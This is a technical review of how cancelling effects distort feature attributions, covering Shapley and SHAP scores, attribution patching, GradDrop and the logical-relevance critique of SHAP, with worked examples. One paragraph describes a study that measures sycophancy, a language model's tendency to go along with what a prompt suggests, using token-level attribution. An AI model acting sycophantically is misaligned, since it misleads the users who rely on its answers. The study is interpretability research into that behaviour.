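Shuffling can create impossible inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. It considers explanations based on such inputs unreliable, because the model has to extrapolate far from its training data. A feature might get a high score after shuffling only because the model behaves erratically on such inputs. When deciding whether to discard a feature, this is the safer kind of error, because it leads the analyst to keep a feature that may not matter on real inputs. Averaging only over the original data to avoid impossible inputs would bring back the problem with the ring, as long as the value function still uses the model's outputs away from the data.

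Small scores can mislead in the opposite direction, by making features that matter on the real data look unimportant. Suppose ten features always share the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model outputs their product. After each column is shuffled independently, only one row in 1,024 is expected to contain all ones, so the output is nearly always 0 and every feature's mean absolute SHAP value is below 0.04. A constant output of 0 is nearly perfect on the shuffled data but wrong on half of the real data. An exact zero throughout the extended support carries over to the real data, but a small average error may not.

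A high score after shuffling doesn't show that a feature adds information, either. Zheng and Raskutti consider a chain in which X₁ determines X₂, X₂ determines X₃ and X₃ determines the outcome, with random noise at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to the prediction. But if the value function measures how well the known features predict the outcome, X₁ and X₂ still have positive Shapley values, because they help when X₃ is unknown. Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the Shapley average with the smallest marginal contribution, which is zero for both X₁ and X₂.

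Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend their procedure as a first choice for removing features, since better methods exist. They want to make a common practice valid. They constructed all their counterexamples and didn't test how often a feature is hidden this way in trained models on real data.

The theorems also don't cover single predictions, where a score can be zero even though the feature matters. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single SHAP explanation may reveal nothing about how a complex model behaves, even if the model has no interactions, because the scores can change sharply between similar inputs. The paper proposes that whoever provides the explanation should also report how stable the scores are around the input and which conclusions the scores support.

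## How much does cancellation distort attributions inside language models?

In the language models where researchers have measured it, cancellation changes which components rank among the most important, but most of the ranking stays the same. Effects with opposite signs can cancel between paths through the network, between prompts, and between token positions. Errors in the gradient make this worse because, when two large effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can erase the difference between them.

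### Activation patching and its fast estimate

In an example of activation patching from Kramár and colleagues, the clean prompt names Barcelona and leads the model to its country, and the noise prompt does the same with Beijing. The effect of a component n is the change in a metric L, such as the negative log probability of "Spain", when n takes its value from the noise prompt and the later layers recompute:

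I(n) = L(clean run with n at its noise value) − L(clean run)

Attribution patching replaces the extra run with a gradient from the clean run:

Î(n) = (n(noise) − n(clean)) · ∂L/∂n

Apart from its sign, this is the gradient times the difference from a baseline, which comes from the noise prompt. Flat regions and turning points therefore distort it in the same way they distort gradient scores for input features.

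Kramár and colleagues first screen components with attribution patching, then run activation patching on those with the largest absolute estimates. This second step exposes overestimates. Underestimates do more harm, because a component with an estimate near zero is never checked with activation patching.

Attributions can also underestimate effects when nothing cancels. An attention head distributes weights between 0 and 1 over the tokens it reads, and when a weight is already close to 0 or 1, its gradient is almost zero even if the patch would change the weight a lot. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For attention components in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, this fix accounted for most of the improvement on the Barcelona prompts.

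The choice of metric can also produce attribution scores of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching fails with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between the original and patched outputs is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every component scores zero however much it matters.

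Attribution patching's estimates can be rough even with a suitable metric. Syed and colleagues compared them with activation patching results for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and judging by the fitted line, attribution patching roughly doubled the size of the effects.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a transformer, the design behind these models, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. A component can therefore affect the model's output directly, along the residual stream, or indirectly, through later layers that read its contribution.

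A component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, like the two routes in DeepLIFT's network for the smaller of two inputs. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. Because the later layers aren't linear, the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%. Attribution patching then estimates the total effect as 0.1, a tenth of its true value. If both effects had been 0.5, the total would still be 1, but the same 10% error in the indirect effect would have given an estimate of 1.05.

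Kramár and colleagues designed a method called GradDrop for this problem. For a single pair of prompts and a model with L layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
2. Run one backward pass for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every route through the layer.
3. Multiply each component's modified gradients by its change in activation, which gives L estimates per component.
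4. Add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking a component's own layer removes its whole effect, so one of the L estimates is always zero. GradDrop averages the results over a set of prompt pairs.

Suppose the component in the example is in the second of four layers and its indirect effect runs entirely through the third. Blocking each layer in turn gives estimates of 0.1, 0, 10 and 0.1, so the GradDrop score is 10.2/3 = 3.4. This overstates the total effect of 1, but it moves the component up the list for verification. The gain is smaller in deeper models because only one estimate avoids the cancellation. With 36 layers and the same routes, the score would be 0.38. GradDrop can also miss a cancellation between two routes that run through the same layer, since blocking that layer removes both.

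To check whether cancellation had caused the underestimates, Kramár and colleagues calculated the direct-effect ratio, the size of a neuron's direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. A ratio above 1 requires an indirect effect of the opposite sign. They examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had underrated most severely on the Barcelona prompts and whose estimates GradDrop had corrected. Two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

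These correspond to cancellation ratios of about 0.90 and 0.96 between the direct and indirect effects. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect effect could reduce the estimate to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect routes.

Such neurons seem to be rare. Kramár and colleagues found most of the important components using attribution patching without GradDrop, and severe underestimates were a small minority. They also found that this cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. They recommend GradDrop for single pairs but leave it out of their recommendations for larger sets of prompts.

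### When later layers compensate

A component's true total effect can also be close to zero, because later components sometimes compensate when it is patched, as Kramár and colleagues note. If the component's direct effect is 10 and the later layers' response contributes −10, activation patching measures a total effect of 0. The gradient may already estimate both parts correctly, in which case a more accurate estimate would still be zero.

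GradDrop gives the component a high score in this case too, because blocking the compensating layer leaves the direct effect of 10. The component then reaches verification by activation patching, which measures the total effect again. That effect is 0, so verification removes the component from the list. The zero correctly measures the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model responds.

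Ranking components by their direct effects would avoid the offset, and direct effects take little compute to calculate for every component. However, this ranking misses components that matter only because later ones use their output. It also gives a score of zero to everything before the last token position, because information from earlier positions reaches the prediction only through attention in later layers.

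Compensation may also explain why searches for circuits give unstable results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. Circuits with different connections often performed the task equally well. Makou and colleagues suggest that many connections are individually dispensable because the computation can take redundant or compensatory routes. A connection may therefore take part in the computation even if its individual effect is small.

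### Opposite effects on different prompts

Researchers usually want to know which components matter for a task, so they average effects over many pairs of prompts. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution with the signs kept until the average is complete, but their estimate drops the signs first:

Contribution: c(n) = |E[I(n)]|

Estimate: ĉ(n) = E[|Î(n)|]

Suppose a component's true effects on two pairs are +5 and −4, so its contribution is their average, 0.5. If attribution patching estimates the effects as +4.5 and −4.4, the signed average is 0.05. Each estimate is off by no more than 10%, but the average is off by 90%, for the same reason as with opposing routes. Averaging the absolute values gives 4.45, which greatly overestimates the contribution but ensures that the component gets checked. Kramár and colleagues took this approach from Syed and colleagues, who had averaged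 absolute scores over prompts.

Kramár and colleagues measured cancellation in Pythia models of several sizes, using the cancellation ratio of a component's activation-patching effects over all prompt pairs. They tested the models on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. Six names give 120 pairs of prompts. They concluded that effects often cancel across prompts, but they didn't measure how much this changes the ranking of components.

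Noise alone can produce a high ratio. If a component's effects all had the same size and a random sign, the ratio over 120 independent pairs would average about 0.93, which is almost complete cancellation. The ratio is therefore more informative for components with large effects, and Kramár and colleagues report it separately for components at different percentiles of total absolute effect.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a component when no effects cancel. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that respond only to one particular name. Averaging over all six names makes their effects look small, even if their absolute values are used.

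### Opposite effects at different token positions

Automatic circuit discovery scores the edges (connections) between components and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. Edge attribution patching (Syed et al.) sums each edge's effects across positions.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the signs matter in this sum by ranking the edges of the 2019 model GPT-2 small in two ways on the name-completion task. For one ranking, they summed absolute scores over all positions and examples. For the other, they summed signed scores over the positions within each example, then added up the absolute values of those sums across examples. As a control, they compared the rankings that the same method produced on three subsets of the data.

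| Edges compared | Edges that differ | Edges that differ in the control | Rank correlation | Rank correlation in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

Keeping the signs therefore replaces about one in six of the top 1% of edges, over four times as many as changing the data does. Both rankings are based on gradient estimates, so comparing them doesn't show which is closer to the results of activation patching.

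Adding scores over positions also lets an edge with small scores at many positions overtake one with a single large score, even if no signs differ. This effect is just as large as cancellation. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by the sum of absolute scores and by the largest absolute score at any position, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges differed, against 3.6% in the control. Taking absolute values before adding prevents cancellation but not this effect.

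They solve this by giving each edge a separate score at each position. They also have to score edges between positions, which exist only inside attention heads. To do this, the method recomputes the head's output with one of its inputs replaced and multiplies the change by the gradient. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to reproduce the model's behaviour about as well. Only part of this gain can come from avoiding cancellation, because a position-aware circuit can also include an edge at one position and leave it out everywhere else.

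Token positions don't line up across texts of different lengths, so Haklay and colleagues divide each text into spans by role, such as the subject of a sentence. "War" in one example and "Black Plague" in another then count as the same position. They score each span by adding up the signed scores of its tokens, then average over examples with the signs kept, so opposite effects can still cancel within a span or between examples.

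Makou and colleagues measured cancellation over positions in the five Pythia models on the copying task. They used a variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over ten steps between the two prompts. When they added the signed scores over positions, 7% to 13% of the total absolute score cancelled.

This figure and the 17.1% for GPT-2 small measure different things. Makou and colleagues measured how much of the total score disappears, whereas Haklay and colleagues counted how many edges drop out of the top group. If every edge lost exactly 10% of its score, the ranking wouldn't change. But if 99 of 100 edges score about 10 each at a single position and the other scores +10 and −10 at two positions, only about 2% of the total cancels, and the edge with the largest absolute score still falls from first place to last.

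The tasks also differed in their opportunities for cancellation. In the copying task, the two prompts were identical up to the repeated part, so all earlier positions scored exactly zero and only five positions could have nonzero scores. The last of these, where the model makes its prediction, had between 64% and 74% of the total absolute score. Neither result gives a general rate for language models, and both come from models far smaller than those widely used today.

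Cancellation also arises when researchers add up the scores of input tokens. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) applies integrated gradients to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what a prompt suggests. Across five language models and 2.44 million tokens, about half of the scores were negative. The largest negative scores were mostly for punctuation, common words such as "the", and formatting.

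The study's measure is a ratio of positive token scores. With net scores, the denominator could come close to zero, which made the ratio unstable. Net scores also gave significant results in only 31 of 75 configurations, compared with 57 for positive scores. The choice of score therefore affects the conclusions, but this difference doesn't show that positive scores are more accurate. Leaving out negative scores also discards information about which tokens push against the model's answer.

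### Corrections for curvature and for cancellation

Recent corrections to attribution patching mostly address curvature, meaning that the effect of a patch isn't proportional to the size of the change in activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for this change and H for the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, and split the true effect into three parts:

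I(n) = ∂L/∂n · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first part is the attribution-patching estimate. Computing the second takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require building the whole matrix. If the change is large enough for the remainder to matter, the method divides the change into K equal steps and applies the correction at each one. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

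The following results give the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

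In Pythia-410M, the changes in activation were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. The correction also did little for factual questions in Gemma-2-2B. Where it works, it can raise the rank of an underrated component. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

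Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from the network after the patched component. In three model families, this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So recomputing only the first step after a patch, as the fix for attention weights does, leaves much of the error uncorrected.

A reliability score determines which estimates the method corrects. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. If the estimate is exactly zero, the score is set to infinity, so the method always applies the correction. This would help with the KL divergence, where every first-order estimate is zero but the second-order terms generally aren't.

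The score is a coarse filter. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. A very small estimate can get a high score because opposing routes have nearly cancelled or because the component has little effect.

Two hypothetical components show how these methods handle cancellation. Component A is the one from the earlier example, where the gradient's error comes entirely from the second-order term. Component B has a direct effect that later layers offset completely, and the gradient estimates it without error. Both components have the same routes through a four-layer model.

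| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 10 | 10 |
| Indirect effect | −9 | −10 |
| Total effect, from activation patching | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching with the second-order term | 1 | 0 |
| GradDrop | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The second-order correction recovers A's total effect because curvature caused the error and near-cancellation only magnified it. It leaves B at zero because B's effects really do offset each other. GradDrop addresses the cancellation itself and gives both components high scores, but it can't tell them apart. Neither method prevents cancellation when effects really differ in sign between prompts or positions. Preventing that requires taking absolute values before adding the scores, or keeping the scores separate.

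Another method, Guided-AP, relies on an observation in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. Guided-AP runs activation patching on a small sample of components and adds the median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

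With 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Its correction is based on the median error, which can include errors from any source, so it isn't specific to curvature. It also shifts the estimate for every unmeasured component by the same amount, so it can't undo a cancellation that affects only one of them.

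Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts, but errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average. If a component's error is +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest, its average error is zero and no fixed correction would help. Its estimate is still off by 3 every time, so the component should be measured exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the signed error to correct estimates and a separate model of the error's size to choose which components to measure.

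The learned corrections reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79% in two models. On the name task, they increased the error by 52% in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with selection bias, because the method chooses its measurements by the size of the estimates rather than at random.

The way Guided-AP chooses components also limits how well it can handle cancellation. On each earlier prompt, it first measures the components with the largest absolute estimates, and on factual questions it measured only 13% to 18% of the attention heads. A component whose opposing routes keep its estimate near zero on every prompt would be among the last it measures.

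## Is a zero for an influential feature an error in the method or in the reading?

It is a mistake to read a Shapley value of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant, because none of the axioms behind Shapley values supports that conclusion. One group of critics argues that the method is also at fault. They propose a different value function, for which a zero does prove irrelevance in a particular logical sense, but their scores don't show the size or direction of each effect.

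### Relevance as a matter of logic

Huang and Marques-Silva started the dispute in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) by comparing Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

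The argument for this standard is that each minimal sufficient set is a rule that if these features have these values, the model gives this prediction. As Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an irrelevant feature appears in none of these rules, and adding it to one would contribute nothing to the guarantee. It is also missing from every minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction.

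One of their examples has four features that are each 0 or 1. The function outputs 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and also at (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). At the input (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0, and there are two minimal sufficient sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Yes | −1/8 |
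| x₂ | Yes | −1/3 |
| x₃ | No | +1/12 |
| x₄ | Yes | 0 |

The contributions of x₄ cancel. If only x₁ = 0 is known, (0, 1, 1, 1) is the only possible input with an output of 1, so learning that x₄ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/8 to 1/4. If only x₂ = 0 is known, the only such input is (1, 0, 1, 0), so learning that x₄ = 1 lowers the expected output from 1/8 to 0. Two more contributions, +1/4 and −1/4, cancel in the same way when x₃ is also known, and the rest are zero. Yet x₄ can help change the prediction, because setting x₁ to 1 and x₄ to 0 changes the output to 1, while neither change does so alone.

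### Proofs for functions of any size

Small examples like this could be rare curiosities. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that they are not confined to small functions. For Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, they prove that:

- for every n ≥ 3, some function of n features gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score
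- for every odd n ≥ 3, some function gives a relevant feature a score of zero
- for every even n ≥ 4, some function does both for the same input
- for every n ≥ 4, some function gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score of all.

The proofs combine smaller functions, using an extra feature to choose between them. In the simplest case, the output equals x₂ if x₃ = 1 and x₁ if x₃ = 0. At (1, 1, 1), x₃ is relevant because {x₂, x₃} is a minimal sufficient set. If only x₁ is known, learning that x₃ = 1 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, because the output no longer depends on x₁. If only x₂ is known, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. These two changes cancel because sets of the same size have equal weight, and the other two contributions are zero, so x₃ scores zero. The same cancellation occurs among 2m + 1 features when x₁ and x₂ are replaced with two copies of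 any non-constant function of m features and both copies have the same input values.

Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to regression, because Boolean classifiers could be criticized as artificial for treating class labels as numbers. The extension includes Lipschitz continuous functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. One example is the earlier continuous function with the parameter α, where the irrelevant feature's score equals α and so can be arbitrarily large. They also outline but do not fully carry out a construction for functions with any required number of derivatives. It replaces the function in narrow strips around its creases with polynomials that match the values and derivatives at the strips' edges and leave the average output unchanged.

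These existence proofs all show that misleading cases exist at every size, but such cases could still be rare in trained models. The abstract of the first 2023 paper makes a stronger claim than this, stating that Shapley values "will necessarily yield provably misleading information".

### A value function that never falls

The critics have since narrowed their target. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function that explanation methods put into it. Their main replacement is

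v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

Adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check. The value function therefore never falls as the set grows, and every marginal contribution is 0 or 1.

Contributions cannot cancel in a Shapley value if adding a feature never lowers the value function. A Shapley value is an average with positive weights, so if no contribution is negative, the average is zero only when every contribution is zero. This is why a SAGE value of zero is conclusive for an optimal model with cross-entropy loss.

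For the new scores, a zero is equivalent to irrelevance:

1. Suppose a feature has a non-zero score. Then some set S is insufficient but becomes sufficient when the feature joins it. Remove features from the enlarged set until it is minimal. The feature must still be there, since otherwise the minimal set would lie inside S and S would have been sufficient. So the feature is relevant.
2. Suppose a feature is relevant. Take a minimal sufficient set that contains it and remove the feature. What remains is insufficient, so the feature contributes 1 to it and has a positive score.

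In the four-feature example, a set is sufficient if it contains x₂ and at least one of x₁ and x₄. The corrected scores are 1/6 for x₁, 2/3 for x₂, 0 for x₃ and 1/6 for x₄.

Létoffé and colleagues also consider a value function that indicates whether changing the features in S could alter the prediction. It gives exactly the same scores, so it has the same guarantee. A third version, which uses the proportion of inputs that keep the prediction when the features in S are fixed, does not. Existing SHAP software can estimate this proportion once each output has been recoded as 1 if it matches the explained prediction and 0 if it doesn't. But the proportion can fall when a feature becomes known, as it does from 3/4 to 1/2 in the three-feature example, so contributions can still cancel. For a Boolean function, the recoding either changes nothing or swaps 0 and 1, so x₄ in the four-feature example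 still scores zero.

Létoffé and colleagues ran both versions of the software on all 112 possible inputs to six decision trees. The standard version ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the recoded version never did. The trees came from the critics' own collection of counterexamples, so 43 in 112 isn't an estimate for ordinary trees. The recoded version still lacks a guarantee, and a clean result on six trees doesn't provide one.

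### The cost of the corrected scores

The guarantee makes the scores harder to compute. For some classes of logic circuit, polynomial-time algorithms can compute standard SHAP scores, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely. If a table lists the output for every input, the computation takes polynomial time in the table's size, but the table doubles with each additional binary feature.

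*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore estimates the scores with a tool called nuSHAP. It adds the features in many random orders and records which feature makes the set sufficient. It tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead of all of them.

Both shortcuts weaken the guarantee. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is always exactly zero. But a relevant feature can also get an estimate of zero if the random orders miss the sets in which it matters, as Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge. And if the sample contains no input that would break a set, the tool counts the set as sufficient, even though it may not be sufficient for the model. A zero from nuSHAP is therefore inconclusive because the tool may have missed cases, while a zero from SHAP is inconclusive because effects may have cancelled.

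Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the top five features ranked by SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rank half the weight of the one above it. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.37 for the Adult income data and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. Running times were comparable, though nuSHAP was faster on the digit images (49 seconds per image against 281 for SHAP) and slower on the smallest data sets.

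The study concludes that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of the tests and notes that the overlap never reached 1. However, the weights add up to only 0.97 over the first five ranks and 0.94 over the first four, so even identical rankings would get these scores unless the software rescales the total. The highest overlap observed was 0.97 on a six-feature data set and 0.94 on iris, which has four features, so the tools probably agreed completely on some inputs. They clearly disagreed on the digits, but a low overlap shows only that the tools measure different things, and the study doesn't separate cancellation from other causes.

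### What the axioms guarantee

The opposing view is that a Shapley value divides a total among players, as Létoffé and colleagues themselves describe it, and is not a test for irrelevance. The null-player axiom guarantees a zero for a feature that never changes the value function, but no axiom guarantees that a feature with a zero never changes it. On this view, x₄ scores zero because its positive and negative contributions to the total cancel, and the mistake is reading the zero as evidence that it has none.

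*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance may be different and unrelated measures of importance. It replies that Shapley values would mislead decision-makers under any such interpretation. It adds that their use in explanation rests on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's explicit 2010 claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

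This reply fails for x₃. The model does depend on x₃, since changing x₃ from 0 to 1 at (0, 1, 0, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1. The score of 1/12 for x₃ therefore doesn't violate any axiom, and x₃ lacks influence only in the critics' sense, which is about the prediction at (0, 0, 1, 1).

The reply is stronger for x₄. According to Létoffé and colleagues, the 2010 work also supports the converse reading, that a score of zero indicates no contribution. That reading is wrong, but it comes from the research that brought Shapley values into machine learning, so careless users are only partly to blame.

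He and Shaposhnik (2025), quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, defend SHAP by its results. They acknowledge that it has limitations but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries in science, engineering and business. The critics answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and they call for a reassessment of the main conclusions drawn from SHAP. Once an experiment has confirmed a discovery, the discovery no longer depends on the SHAP score that suggested it. But these successes are weak evidence about false zeros, because researchers seldom test a feature that they have dismissed.

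### Different kinds of irrelevance

Much of the disagreement is about what "irrelevant" means. Raskutti and colleagues separate several meanings:

| Kind | A feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing it alone never changes the model's output |
| Statistical, marginal | it is independent of the outcome |
| Statistical, conditional | it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known |
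| Predictive | removing it doesn't raise the lowest error that the chosen type of model can reach |
| Causal | setting it to another value in the world doesn't change the distribution of the outcome |

A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and essential in another. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, each bit is independent of the outcome, but together they determine it. A feature that affects only how widely the outcome varies is irrelevant to a model that predicts the average, even though it has a causal effect. The critics' logical relevance is closest to functional relevance, but it concerns a single prediction.

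The choice matters in work on fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness criteria each require a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, to be irrelevant in a different sense. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, equalised odds requires independence given the true outcome, and counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would leave predictions unchanged. An interventional SHAP value of zero for the attribute establishes none of these. Even if the model ignores the attribute, its predictions can depend on other features correlated with it or caused by it.

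Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish the irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the irrelevance a zero actually shows. Integrated gradients is meant to detect functional irrelevance along a path, but a zero doesn't show this, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. Leave-one-covariate-out importance compares the lowest achievable error with and without a feature, so apart from estimation error, a zero shows predictive irrelevance by definition.

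A method that avoids averaging can still give an influential feature a zero. MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest marginal contribution, identifies its target only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Suppose that Y = X₁X₂, where the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, and that the value function is the reduction in squared error achieved by the best possible prediction. Either feature alone reduces the error by 0, and both together reduce it by 1. The Shapley value is ½ for each, and nothing cancels because this value function never falls when a feature is added. Each feature's smallest contribution is 0, so MinShap gives both a zero. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues with products of this kind, MinShap scored every feature at zero.

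### Where each measure fails

Logical relevance does not measure how much a feature changes the output. For f = 100x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the Shapley values for the output of 101 at (1, 1) are 50 and 0.5. If any change in the output counts, only the two features together are sufficient to guarantee that output, so the corrected scores are ½ each.

Létoffé and colleagues allow outputs within a distance δ of each other to count as the same. When δ reaches 1, x₁ alone is sufficient and the corrected scores jump to 1 and 0, although the model hasn't changed. These scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

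Logical relevance also counts a change in the output no matter how rare it is. Consider a model with 20 binary features that outputs 1 if at least ten of the first 19 are 1, or if the first nine and the twentieth are all 1. The twentieth feature affects the output in only one of the 524,288 settings of the other features. It is still relevant when all 20 features are 1, because it forms a minimal sufficient set with the first nine. Its corrected score is about 0.0000005. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran nuSHAP with an error tolerance of 0.0015, which is far too large to distinguish this score from zero.

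Dividing credit has the opposite weakness, since it can hide the only feature that could change a decision. In the regression tree where x₁ = 1 guarantees the prediction, x₁ scores zero and all the credit goes to x₂. This is a valid division of the difference between the prediction and the average, but it is useless to someone who wants to contest the decision, because changing x₂ alone would have no effect.

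Corrected scores are better suited to that person's question, because if a feature's exact corrected score is zero, changing that feature alone can't alter the prediction by more than the threshold. They are less suited to showing whether the model uses a feature at all. For example, x₃ has a corrected score of zero at (0, 0, 1, 1), even though the model depends on it.

### How common is cancellation?

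Raskutti and colleagues leave open how often cancellation occurs in causal Shapley values. With these values, unlike interventional SHAP values, setting one feature also changes the features it causes.

Because of this, even a model without interactions can give a causal Shapley value of zero. Suppose that f = x₁ + x₂, both features have mean zero, and x₁ causes x₂ so that raising x₁ by 1 lowers x₂ by 2 on average. If x₁ comes first, its contribution is x₁ − 2x₁ = −x₁. If it comes second, x₂ is already fixed and the contribution is +x₁. The causal Shapley value of x₁ is therefore zero for every input, while its interventional SHAP value is x₁.

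The critics haven't established the frequency either. Huang and Marques-Silva are confident that a significant number of Boolean functions are affected, but they don't count them in their proofs. Even if they did, we could infer little about trained regression models from the number of exact zeros. When all inputs are equally likely, the expected output of a small Boolean function can take only a few values, so exact ties are easy to produce. Exact ties are unlikely with real-valued outputs and an uneven background, so a useful survey would have to count scores that are close to zero because large contributions nearly cancel.

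## Which calculations reveal a feature whose effects have cancelled?

The most direct way to reveal a feature whose effects have cancelled is to change the feature and run the model again. Splitting the score into its parts helps explain why it is near zero, and squaring the effects before adding them helps measure the feature's importance across a data set. Each of these checks can miss something that another catches.

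We can try all of these calculations on the function m = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ from Hiabu and colleagues, with independent features that have mean zero and variance one. At the input (1, −1), the output is −2, compared with an average of 0. The SHAP value of x₁ is 0, and the SHAP value of x₂ is the full −2.

### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, split each SHAP value into a row of a matrix. The entry for two different features i and j is

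Φᵢⱼ = ½ Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features and the weights w(S) add up to one. The bracket measures how much the marginal contribution of i changes when j becomes known. Each of the two features receives half of it. The entry on the diagonal is whatever remains of the feature's SHAP value:

Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ Φᵢⱼ

At (1, −1), x₁ contributes 1 if x₂ is unknown and −1 if x₂ is known. The difference is −2, so each feature gets −1 for the interaction.

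| | x₁ | x₂ | Row total (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The first row shows the two offsetting entries, the main effect of 1 and the interaction share of −1.

The matrix of SHAP interaction values can be calculated quickly for tree models. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm calculated ordinary SHAP values for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The matrix requires two such calculations per feature, one with the feature known and one with it unknown, so it would take about 16 seconds for the same model. For other models, calculating the matrix exactly requires evaluating the value function for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, as it does for exact SHAP values.

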